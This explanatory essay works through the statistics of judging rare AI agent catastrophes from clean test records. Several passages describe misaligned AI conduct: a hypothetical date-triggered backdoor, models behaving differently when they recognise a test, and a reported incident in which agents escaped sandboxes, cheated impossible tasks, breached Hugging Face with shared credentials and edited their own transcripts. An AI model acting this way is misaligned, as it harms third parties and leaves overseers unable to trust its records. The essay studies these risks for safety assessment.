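Evidence changes a belief only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by this ratio. A ratio of 10 turns even odds into 10 to 1. Observations with a ratio of 1 leave the odds unchanged, however many there are, because their ratios multiply to 1.

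### A failure that testing cannot reveal

Suppose a reviewer has two hypotheses about the agent. The first, with a probability of 95%, is that it never causes the catastrophe. The second, with a probability of 5%, is that it causes the catastrophe in one in ten runs where a particular condition holds, and never otherwise. The condition is absent from every test and present in one deployment run in 10,000. It could be an ordinary fault, such as an offline backup server. The agent might sometimes delete the only copy of a database when the backup is offline, and testing would miss this if the company's test environment always had a working backup.

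Both hypotheses imply that every test will be clean, so each clean test has a likelihood ratio of 1. After 10,000 clean tests, or 10 billion, the probability of the second hypothesis is still 5%.

Under the second hypothesis, a deployment run ends in catastrophe with probability 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000. The reviewer gives that hypothesis a 5% probability, so the chance of a catastrophe on the next deployment run is 1 in 2 million. But over a million deployment runs, the second hypothesis implies ten catastrophes on average, so at least one is almost certain if it is true. The chance of a catastrophe during the deployment is therefore about 5%.

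Clean deployment runs do lower the 5%, because the condition could have occurred in any of them:

| Clean runs observed | Probability of the hidden failure |
|---|---|
| Any number of tests | 5% |
| 10,000 deployment runs | 4.5% |
| 100,000 deployment runs | 1.9% |
| 300,000 deployment runs | 0.26% |
| 29 tests with the condition present | 0.25% |

Learning this way is dangerous because the company would have taken nearly all of the risk by the time it had the reassurance. Before the first of those 300,000 deployment runs, the chance that at least one will end in catastrophe is 4.75%. Testing under the right condition would give the same reassurance after 29 runs, but the testers would have to know which condition to create.

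A reviewer who treated a million clean tests as a million clean deployment runs would lower the probability of the hidden failure from 5% to about 2 in a million, when it should still be 5%. Conservative Bayesian inference does not correct this mistake, because it also assumes that tests and deployment share one failure rate.

### Why an AI system might have such a condition

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) imagined a model whose behavior depends on the date. The model infers the current year from the documents it reads. It behaves exactly as its developers want until it infers that the year is 2032, and then it does something completely different.

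Testers could try to trigger the change by altering the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might detect the test from other details that did not fit. Hilton added that cryptography provides theoretical cases in which nobody can feasibly construct the input that triggers a behaviour. He hopes that methods for examining the model's internals will do better.

A date is a worse trigger for failure than an offline backup server, because it makes early deployment runs as uninformative as tests. A clean run before 2032 has a likelihood ratio of 1, since it is equally likely whether or not the model has the trigger. From 2032 on, every run meets the condition for failure. If the failure rate then became one in ten, a company running its agent about 2,700 times a day would average 270 catastrophes on the first day. Hilton offered this as a toy example, and it isn't evidence that such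 a model exists. But it shows why he cares about failures too rare to turn up in a billion samples, since they can become common when the inputs change.

A model might also fail only when it isn't being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its good behaviour in those tests would be no evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

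Recent measurements suggest that models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort records of past interactions into these two groups. All 12 did clearly better than chance, and within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic. Asking models directly also measures only what they can recognise, and Li and colleagues leave open whether models act on that recognition when nobody asks.

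The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as when they did not, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly that they were in a test, and more when researchers suppressed that reasoning. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

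If a model recognises only some tests, clean results are weaker evidence but still worth something. Suppose a model would fail once in 1,000 runs that it took for real use, but never in a run that it recognised as a test. If it recognised no tests, about 3,000 clean ones would cut the odds of this hypothesis, relative to the hypothesis that the model never fails, to a twentieth of their starting value. The same reduction would take about 30,000 clean tests if it recognised 90% of them, and about 300,000 if it recognised 99%. If it recognised every test, no number of clean tests would achieve this reduction.

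The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported no confirmed sabotage. They took this as some evidence against a tendency to sabotage, but warned that a model might do so only when it was highly confident it would not be caught, or in response to a trigger they had not tested.

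Souly and colleagues also point out that a test can still be informative when the model suspects it is being tested. A model may suspect this because the simulated surroundings look fake or because the task is unusually sensitive. Better simulation can reduce the first kind of suspicion, and theirs did. The second kind would also arise in deployment if the model met the same sensitive tasks there, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. A test loses its value when the model's beliefs about its situation differ between the test and deployment, and that difference changes its behaviour.

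### How much a clean red-team result can show

Even when tests include the dangerous condition, a clean result may barely favour one hypothesis over another. In a *red-team evaluation*, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. For a given testing budget, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the most that one result can move a reviewer's odds and calls this the *evidential ceiling*.

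The calculation compares a worrying harm rate, p, with an acceptable rate that is a fraction r of it. If n prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio for the worrying rate is

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a failure rate of 0.1% is worrying and 0.05% is acceptable, a clean result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one. A reviewer who began with even odds between the two rates would still give the worrying one a probability of 44%.

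The evidence weakens further as the rates fall. Suppose testers want a clean record to halve the odds that the failure rate is the worrying one rather than half that rate. They need 138 clean trials when the worrying rate is 1%, 1,386 when it is 0.1% and 138,629 when it is 0.001%. With 100,000 trials, a clean record can halve the odds only if the worrying rate is at least about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that below this limit, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

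The limit depends on which failure rates the reviewer is comparing. If the alternative to 1 in 72,000 is no failures at all, the same 100,000 clean trials cut the odds of the 1 in 72,000 rate to a quarter of what they were. The limit also depends on how much evidence the decision requires, which Kaur derives from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a likelihood ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying failure rate is 1%, and about 92,000 if it is 0.01%. Neither number is nearly enough to test for the rate of 1 in 100 million that the agent needs.

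Kaur also compares a clean result with one that contains a single harmful answer. For 520 prompts, and an acceptable rate half the worrying one, the likelihood ratios for the worrying rate are:

| Worrying rate | No harmful answers | One harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.995 |

A clean record and a single harmful answer are equally strong evidence when the worrying rate is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, the harmful answer is stronger evidence, and for very rare harms it doubles the odds while a clean record hardly changes them. Kaur describes the clean record as the stronger evidence above that rate, but above about 1 in 375 a single harmful answer also favours the acceptable rate, because the worrying rate would have produced several. A clean record therefore counts for more in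 the model's favour than one harmful answer counts against it only when the worrying rate is between those two values.

One reproducible example is almost conclusive evidence that a model can produce a harm, but no clean result can show nearly as conclusively that it can't. When the harm is a catastrophe, the reviewer has to make a judgment without waiting for an example.

Kaur then compares eight public test suites with these requirements. The largest has 2,100 items. At a harm rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough that an unsafe model would give no harmful answers less than 5% of the time. At 0.1%, none is large enough. At that rate, an unsafe model would get through AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time and through the largest suite 12% of the time. At 1 in 100,000, a suite would need about 300,000 prompts to meet the same standard. The audit uses only the size of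 each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it measures what the suites could detect, not how safe any model is. Two of the eight measure something other than harmful answers. One tests whether models refuse safe requests, and the other is a multiple-choice exam.

All of these figures depend on treating the prompts as independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 prompts can provide much less evidence than 520 independent ones. Kaur works for APIsec, a security company that might benefit from doubts about free public benchmarks, but the formulas are standard and readers can check them.

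More skilled testing can make a clean result stronger evidence of safety. Suppose a team of attackers would find a harmful output in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team tries once and finds nothing, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Matching that with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if the worrying failure rate is 0.1%. But if the team would succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would give a ratio of only 0.67. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a clean result persuasive.

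To estimate how often their tests catch a dangerous ability, testers need a reference model known to have it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the tests' success rate on them. The estimate will be too high if the model under review recognises when it is being tested and the reference model does not.

Kaur notes that a clean result limits the harm rate only for inputs like those in the test. If harm comes only from a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but common in deployment, the harm rate in deployment can be close to 100% however long the clean record is. The prompts in AdvBench and another well-known test suite were much more similar to one another than to 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. That is unsurprising for prompts meant to imitate attackers. Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to compare them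 with.

### Why scoring rewards "never"

When almost every outcome is ordinary, scoring forecasters' predictions does little to show a company which of them to trust, because a forecaster who sees the danger and one who ignores it get nearly the same score.

The *logarithmic score* is −ln(p), measured in *nats*, where p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower totals are better. On each trial without a catastrophe, a forecaster who gives a catastrophe zero probability scores 0, and one who gives it a 1 in 10,000 chance scores about 0.0001 nats. After 10,000 such trials, the first forecaster is ahead by about one nat, and the lead keeps growing until a catastrophe happens. On that trial, the second forecaster scores 9.2 nats and the first scores infinity.

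The reviewer with the 5% hypothesis would fall behind by even less. On tests, that reviewer and the one who says "never" make identical forecasts and get identical scores. In deployment, the gap on a clean record of any length is at most −ln(0.95), or about 0.051 nats, because the reviewer with the 5% hypothesis gives an endless clean record a probability of 95%. A forecaster would lose as much by giving a 95% probability to one ordinary event that then happened. Yet the two reviewers disagree about whether the deployment carries a 5% risk of catastrophe or none.

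*Rock is Strong*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses parables in which a rock with a message on it could replace an expert. In one, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. The queen punishes honest experts for their occasional false alarms and promotes those who secretly consult a rock that reads "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". At those odds, the rock has a 61% chance of being right every year for 500 years.

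The parables also show why such experts should not be counted as extra evidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure of an ordinary outcome may become 99.999% sure after several experts agree, without realising that the experts all used the same rule. An expert who says "safe" regardless of the evidence is as likely to say it about a dangerous agent as about a safe one, so the advice has a likelihood ratio of 1. If ten reviewers approve the agent because nothing has gone wrong so far, their approvals add no evidence beyond the record they all read.

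Mowshowitz objects that the rock would not win if someone kept score over many different questions, because something surprising would soon happen and ruin the score of anyone who had called it impossible. This is a good reason to test forecasters on several kinds of rare event, but it does not help with a single catastrophe that must never happen. The objection also depends on the scoring rule. Mowshowitz mentions the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome. If a catastrophe happened, the penalty would be 1 for a forecast of "never" and 0.9998 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000, so the score would hardly distinguish the two forecasts even then.

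He thinks the queen's real mistake was to reward reassurance. He suggests she work out how often alarms should sound and become suspicious when none do. He also suggests she occasionally dump something strange-smelling by the volcano to see who reports it. A company could similarly plant a dangerous run in the logs its reviewers check. If they miss it, their approval of the other runs is weak evidence that those runs were safe.

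Mowshowitz also defends some of the rocks. If hurricane warnings are right only 2% of the time and each one keeps the ships in port, a town may be better off with a weatherman who never gives one. People can overestimate a rare danger as well as underestimate it. He accepts that the calculation changes greatly if the hurricane would kill everyone. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, deploying the agent does more harm than good in expectation if the catastrophe's harm would be more than 20 times the deployment's benefit.

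A commenter who had worked as a lifeguard estimated that someone was drowning on about one check in 100,000. The commenter wrote that a lifeguard who was right only 99.999% of the time would have let at least one child die.

### Do unprecedented catastrophes have a definite probability?

If clean tests cannot move a reviewer's estimate from 5%, they cannot bring that reviewer into agreement with a colleague who started at 0.5%. A 2026 essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes a similar argument about forecasts of human extinction from AI. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value from the available evidence. The probability of an asteroid impact is canonical, even if no one has seen a similar asteroid hit the Earth, because astronomers agree on the physics and each new measurement of the orbit narrows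 the estimate.

According to the essay, the frameworks themselves are in dispute for AI, and both the optimistic and the pessimistic ones fit everything that has happened so far. Another year without a disaster therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose two people both consider a model in which disaster has a 90% chance and one in which it has a 1% chance. If one person gives the pessimistic model a weight of 80% and the other person gives it 20%, their overall forecasts are 72% and 19%. Evidence that fits both models equally well does not change either forecast.

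New evidence can even move the two people in opposite directions. In the essay's example, an AI model finds a large number of unknown security flaws. A pessimist may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, while an optimist may expect the shock to bring regulation in time. The essay models the gap between their views as a random walk, so it may close far too late to inform any policy decision.

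The paper's second argument is about definitions. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover later, so any workable test will misclassify some futures. This objection does little to weaken a company's forecast for its agent, provided the company has specified the harm, the horizon and the waiting period.

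A commenter replied with the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a moon-sized one approaching, and they know enough physics to predict the result. The commenter argued that people can similarly learn about AI risk from what they already know about algorithms, economics and politics. The arguments for and against disaster rest on claims about how the world works, and those claims have consequences that people can check today.

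The essay's author answered that the inhabitants agree about how meteors work, while the disagreement about AI is about the mechanism. Even a large amount of evidence does not help us choose between rival theories if they all predict it.

The essay is right about what evidence must do, but it assumes the most important step, which is that real rival frameworks give nearly the same probability to everything observed before the catastrophe. Its mathematics shows only that disagreement persists if they do. The hypothesis about the offline backup server, for example, predicts the same clean tests as its rival but a very different result when an engineer switches the server off. Hilton's date-triggered model would contain some mechanism for working out the year and acting on it, which a harmless model would not need. In both cases, more clean tests would not change the reviewer's 5%, but other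 evidence could.

The essay similarly recommends that people with rival views find an observable event that they all expect to come before the catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and agree beforehand which way seeing it, or not seeing it, should move their estimates. A company's reviewers can do the same before each round of tests by writing down how probable each result would be if the agent were safe and if it were not. They can skip a test if every result is as probable in one case as in the other.

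## Checking independence and a constant rate

Tests that include the dangerous condition can still mislead a reviewer who counts them wrongly. Forecasts from a record without failures treat 10,000 runs as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence about one failure rate, which requires three assumptions. Each assumption applies *given the rate*, meaning that someone who already knew the failure rate would learn nothing about the next run from the earlier ones.

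| Condition | How a breach shows | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Runs do not influence one another | Runs share files, messages or accounts, and one failure follows another | The record seems to rule out more than it does, and the forecast understates how many runs could fail together |
| Runs share no hidden cause | Failures cluster by prompt, customer, day or test template | The same |
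| The rate stays the same across versions, users and settings | Minor failures become more or less common after an update or among new users | Too optimistic if the new rate is higher, too pessimistic if it is lower |

The company cannot detect these breaches from a clean record alone. It can examine how the runs came about, and it can also look at minor failures, such as harmless errors in the agent's commands, which are common enough to count. If those failures cluster by customer or rise sharply after an update, catastrophes may too.

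A rate that varies between customers does little harm if future customers come from the same mix, because the forecast then depends only on the average rate. A change in the mix can make the forecast wrong. Suppose only runs for banks can end in the catastrophe, and banks account for 1% of the agent's logged runs but will account for 20% of future ones. Then only 100 of the logged runs and 200,000 of the next million are relevant. If the log-uniform prior applies to bank runs, the chance of a catastrophe in the next million runs rises from 42% to 49%.

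### Repeated prompts and effective sample size

Testers often sample the same prompt many times. Like prompts written from one template, these repeats add less evidence than the same number of unrelated prompts. The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are across repeats of a prompt. It is 0 if knowing the prompt does not help predict the outcome, and 1 if each prompt either always produces a failure or never does.

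Survey statisticians use a simple formula for such cases. If n runs consist of s samples of each prompt, they are worth roughly

n / [1 + (s − 1)ρ]

independent runs. This number is the *effective sample size*. For 100 prompts sampled 100 times each, with ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 50.5, so the 10,000 runs are worth about 200. The rule-of-three bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%.

Extra samples of the same prompts hardly help, but extra prompts do:

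| Test with ρ = 0.5 | Effective sample size | Rule-of-three bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 100 samples each | 198 | 1.5% |
| 100 prompts, 1,000 samples each | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 samples each | 1,818 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 prompts, 1 sample each | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The formula is rough because it describes the uncertainty of an average rather than the chance of seeing no failures. If the failure rates of the 100 prompts follow a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is about 0.6%. If each prompt always fails or never does, the 10,000 runs give exactly as much information as 100 independent runs, and the bound is 3%. All of these bounds are at least 19 times the bound for 10,000 independent runs.

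Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean record because it has no failures to compare, but they can estimate it from minor failures or try several values. Broadwater's main test collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If ρ were 0.5, those answers would give about as much information as 180 independent ones.

The discount applies when deployment will bring new prompts. If the next million runs only repeated the same 100 prompts, 100 clean samples of each would be much better evidence than 200 independent runs. The same formula applies to other groups, such as runs for one customer or tasks from one template.

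### The Klotz model

Failures can also cluster in time. A self-driving car may make a series of mistakes when road conditions suddenly change. A program may corrupt its own memory when it first fails, which makes later failures more likely. Inputs can drift into a range the software handles badly and stay there for a while.

The *Klotz model*, which the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973, is a simple description of such clusters. It has two parameters. The first, x, is the overall probability that a trial fails, and it is the same for every trial. The second, λ, is the probability that a failure follows a failure. Together they fix the probability that a failure follows a success:

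h = (1 − λ)x / (1 − x).

The first trial is clean with probability 1 − x, and each later one stays clean with probability 1 − h, so the chance of n clean trials is

(1 − x)(1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹.

If λ equals x, the trials are independent. If λ is larger, successes and failures each tend to come in long runs, which is *positive dependence*. If λ is smaller, they tend to alternate. For an agent with an overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of completing 10,000 clean runs depends heavily on λ:

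| Chance that a failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of 10,000 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent) | 37% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |
| 100% | 99.99% |

At λ = 90%, failures come in groups of ten on average, so there are a tenth as many groups as there would be separate failures. A clean record of 10,000 runs therefore provides about as much evidence as 1,000 clean independent runs. At λ = 100%, the agent either fails every time or never fails, so the first run determines the results of all the others.

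### Reviewers who doubt independence

A reviewer seldom knows λ but may suspect that runs are not quite independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor and whose failure rate must be at most 1 in 10,000 per demand. Their three imaginary assessors had different Beta priors over the failure rate, and each gave a 5% probability to positive dependence and 5% to negative dependence.

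As clean tests accumulated, each assessor's worst-case confidence that the software met the requirement rose at first, then fell towards zero. Under complete positive dependence, every test has the same result, so software that only just misses the requirement still has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. If the tests are independent, a longer clean record is less likely at any given failure rate above zero, so complete dependence gradually becomes the better explanation. Doubts about negative dependence made no visible difference, because a system that alternated between success and failure would soon have failed.

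The same calculation works for the earlier reviewer who was 90% confident that the agent's failure rate was at most 1 in a million, at a company that required at most 1 in 100,000. Suppose this reviewer also gives a 1% probability to positive dependence. The lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is:

| Clean runs | Certain of independence | 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
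| 100,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 500,000 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 million | Almost 100% | 82% |
| 10 million | Almost 100% | 0.4% |

The last figure falls because the reviewer said only that the rate was probably no higher than 1 in a million, so the worst prior puts it at exactly 1 in a million. At that rate, 10 million clean runs would be very unlikely. The fall doesn't mean that clean runs make an agent dangerous. A reviewer who also gave some probability to much lower rates would avoid most of it.

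*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) made this point for software that might have no faults. If the goal in the stated belief is a failure rate of exactly zero, more clean tests never reduce the worst-case confidence. For a reviewer who is 90% confident that the agent can never fail, that confidence would level off at about 98.9%, because an agent whose test results are completely dependent is almost as likely to produce a clean record as a faultless one.

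In an example from the same paper, a small doubt about independence greatly weakens the conclusion. An assessor wanted a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the software passed 100,000 tests. Assuming independence, the assessor could be 99% confident that the rate was below 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% prior probability of positive dependence, the assessor could be 99% confident only that it was below 1 in 10, a bound about 2,000 times higher. Software that just met the goal had a 37% chance of passing every test if the tests were independent, compared with almost 100% for software just above the goal if they were completely dependent. Passing every test therefore multiplied the odds of complete dependence by about 2.7, which raised its probability to roughly the 1% that a 99% claim allows for error.

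A few isolated failures can help in checking independence, because a failure followed by a success rules out complete dependence. Nobody would accept a catastrophe to learn this, but a company might learn it from minor failures if their causes are similar to those of a catastrophe.

These results concern the overall failure rate x. A forecast for the next million runs depends mainly on h, the chance that a failure follows a success, and the clean record is direct evidence about h. The earlier forecasting formula therefore still works almost exactly, with h in place of the failure rate. In the extreme case, h is zero, and an agent whose first run succeeded would never fail. But a new release or a new group of customers may begin a new sequence, and its first run would fail with probability x.

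The Klotz model cannot represent such a change, because its parameters stay fixed. It also cannot represent longer patterns, such as failures that recur every winter, and it treats all failures as equally serious. Salako and Zhao recommend it mainly for testing whether a conclusion still holds under a small departure from independence.

### One failure or 700?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke the first and second conditions. OpenAI was giving them cybersecurity tests, some of them impossible, in separate *sandboxes* (closed computing environments). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (TechCentral.ie) reports that about 1,200 agents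 exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

The agents influenced one another. By 10 July, one agent had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. An agent later used them to run code on several of the company's servers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that agents also delegated work to each other, and that the others apparently persuaded one agent to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together they pursued goals none could have reached alone.

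The agents' attempts to cheat may also have had a common cause. Ben Bernstein, a security adviser at Huntress, told TechCentral.ie that about 200 impossible tasks had essentially triggered the incident. If so, many agents might have started looking for a way to cheat even without messages from the others. Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it.

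A forecast depends heavily on whether an attack by 700 agents counts as one failure or 700. Suppose a developer has run 1,000 test campaigns of 1,200 agents each, and one of them produced such an attack. These numbers are invented because the total number of comparable campaigns is unknown. Counting agents gives 700 failures in 1.2 million trials. If agents failed independently at that rate, the next campaign would have a 50% chance of at least one failure. If we count campaigns instead, there is one failure in 1,000, and with the uniform prior the chance of another attack in the next campaign is 0.2%.

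Counting 700 independent failures therefore overstates the chance of another attack about 250-fold. It also understates how large an attack would be, because if failures were independent, at most a few of the 1,200 agents would fail at once. A forecaster needs to count the incident as one failure when estimating the chance of another attack, and to estimate separately how many agents an attack would involve, because that number affects the harm.

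The same mistake makes a clean record look like stronger evidence than it is. Ten clean campaigns contain 12,000 clean agent runs, which give a rule-of-three bound of 0.025% per run if each run counts as an independent trial. But if each campaign counts as one trial, the same record cannot rule out a 26% chance of an attack per campaign. Even campaigns may not be independent if agents in different campaigns can reach one another or share the same flaw.

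OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with each other, but they gained both by exploiting its research infrastructure. Separate sandboxes are therefore weak evidence of independence unless someone has tested whether the agents can get around them.

### A new version or a new city

The third condition fails whenever the company changes the agent enough to change its failure rate. Zhao and colleagues studied this problem for a self-driving car that moves to a new city or receives a major software update. Their prior covers two unknown rates, one for the old setting and one for the new. The assessor states a confidence θ that the old rate meets the engineering goal ε and a confidence φ that the new rate is no higher than the old one.

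If r is the highest acceptable rate, the worst prior consistent with these beliefs has three points:

- both rates equal the goal ε, with probability θ + φ − 1
- both rates are at the limit r (strictly, just above it), with probability 1 − θ
- the old rate is as low as possible but the new one is at the limit, with probability 1 − φ.

Miles driven in the old city without a failure are strong evidence against the second possibility, but only miles driven in the new city can be evidence against the third.

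In their example, the car has driven 69 million clean miles in the old city, just enough for an assessor with 90% confidence in the goal to become 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver there. To claim the same for the new city, the car needs:

| Confidence that the new city is no more dangerous | Further clean miles needed there |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
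| 80% | About 170 million |

A 1% doubt thus requires extra testing equal to more than a quarter of the original test. With a 20% doubt, the car needs more miles in the new city than it drove in the old one, even though the assessor has more evidence than before. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor began in the old city with strong confidence in the engineering goal but is less confident about the new city.

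A very long record in the old city can increase the miles needed in the new one. The long record makes an exceptionally low old rate more likely, and the stated beliefs allow the new city to be dangerous in exactly that case. If φ is no higher than 1 − θ, which is 10% here, then in the worst case no amount of driving in the new city gives any confidence that the car is safe there.

The reviewer's confidence in the agent reached 95.7% after 100,000 clean runs. If the reviewer is 99% sure that the next release is no worse, the guaranteed confidence falls to 94.5% before that release has run. If each of the company's four planned releases is 99% likely to be no worse than the one before, the chance that the last is no worse than the original could be as low as 96%, and the guaranteed confidence falls to 91%. If that chance were 80%, the guaranteed confidence would be 73%.

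Forecasters who are willing to use a full prior can do a simpler calculation. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent's 10,000 clean runs apply fully to a new release. Otherwise, the release has an unrelated failure rate, for which the forecaster uses a fresh log-uniform prior from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1. The average of that prior is about 0.0054, so the chance that the next run fails is

0.8 × 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.2 × 0.0054 ≈ 0.0011.

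The forecast for the new release is about 120 times the forecast for the old one. Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that the new release fails often, perhaps once in 100 runs, which a short trial would reveal. After 100 runs of the new release without a failure, its forecast falls to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. After 1,000, it falls to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, about twice the old release's forecast.

The forecast for a million runs changes much less, rising from 42% to 47%, because 10,000 runs without a failure were not strong evidence against the low failure rates that matter over a million runs. A short, contained trial of each release can therefore catch frequent failures, but it does not improve the long-run forecast much.

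A record sometimes still applies after an update. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety system without machine learning could keep a car's overall failure rate roughly constant while the rest of the software changes. For the company, the separate program that rejects large transfers could be that safety system. But Zhao and colleagues note that updating the main system changes which of its failures the safety system has to catch, so the argument holds only approximately.

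### What the log leaves out

A run should count as clean only if the company would have known about a failure. If its log records a fraction d of catastrophes, independently of everything else, n apparently clean runs provide about as much evidence as dn runs with perfect detection. For the agent's 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the catastrophe rate is then 0.06% instead of 0.03% if d = 50%, and 0.3% if d = 10%.

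Detection is harder to estimate when the agent can affect the log. TechCentral.ie reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to "spoof, edit or delete" their own transcripts. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the data. According to Mother Jones, they found it unreliable at this work and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied, but they did not have time to read everything by hand.

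Deciding whether a logged run was a failure may also require judging what would have happened without an intervention. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study of self-driving cars considers a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the car brakes and nothing happens, that doesn't show braking was necessary. An analyst has to work out what would have happened from the data recorded before the intervention. Similarly, if an employee stops an agent halfway through a run, a harmless ending is not evidence that the agent was safe.

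Salako and Muhammad mainly studied logs that do not separate false alarms from missed hazards. The missing distinction has no effect on the guaranteed confidence when there are no failures, but it can have a very large effect after just one. They start with an assessor who is 95% confident in some bound after a record without a failure, then add one failure and ask how many more decisions without a failure would restore 95% confidence.

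The number of clean decisions needed after a failure depends on whether the assessor knows the type of failure and on what minimum rates the prior beliefs require. When the assessor knew the type and had evidence that each type had some minimum rate, a failure after about 900 billion clean decisions meant that about 10 trillion more were needed. In an analysis that ignored the types, about a thousandth as many were needed. When the assessor had a minimum only for the two types combined, no number of clean decisions was enough, because the prior beliefs allowed an acceptable monitor to be incapable of one type of error. In the worst case, one error of that type could therefore rule out every acceptable monitor.

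A company with a clean record can therefore analyze failure types later, but it should start recording them now. Salako and Muhammad suggest logging the software version, the operating conditions and enough input data to judge each decision later. Their results apply only between major updates or changes of environment, and assume that those judgments are correct.

When the assessor doubted independence, the worst-case confidence eventually fell towards zero, as in Salako and Zhao's papers. The worst-case confidence stayed close to the result for independent decisions longer when the assessor was more confident in independence and in the engineering goal.

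### Records that only survivors can keep

A record can also show no failures because it leaves them out. Suppose 100 companies each run an agent 10,000 times at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and any company whose agent causes a catastrophe closes. About 37 companies will remain, with 370,000 failure-free runs between them. A reviewer who pooled these runs would get a rule-of-three bound of about 1 in 123,000, although the true rate is 12 times higher. Including the companies that closed would remove this bias. The same bias arises when a developer withdraws earlier releases that failed and reports only on its current one.

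If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be left to record it, so any record of past years must come from survivors. Sempere raised this objection to using Laplace's rule for the urn of technologies. There are two main positions on whether this selection effect biases an estimate of the risk.

On one view, the clean record is no evidence about the risk. Anyone able to examine it would find no extinction, whether the risk was high or low, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Supporters call this effect the *anthropic shadow*. They say that estimates based on the past are too low, because observers cannot find in their own past the disasters that would have prevented them from existing.

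The opposing view is that survival is evidence. Suppose someone gives even odds to two hypotheses: that humanity was certain to survive the last century, and that it had only a 10% chance. On this view, the probability of the second hypothesis falls from 50% to 9%, because survival was ten times as likely under the first, whereas it would stay at 50% if survival were not evidence. Defenders compare humanity to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

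The second view is more convincing when the observers were alive before the danger began. Before a deployment, a reviewer can estimate how likely humanity is to survive it under each hypothesis, then update on the result as with any other prediction. The first view is stronger for dangers that Earth had to escape before people existed, because nobody was there to make a prediction. Even then, whether it holds depends on a disputed question about what people may infer from their own existence.

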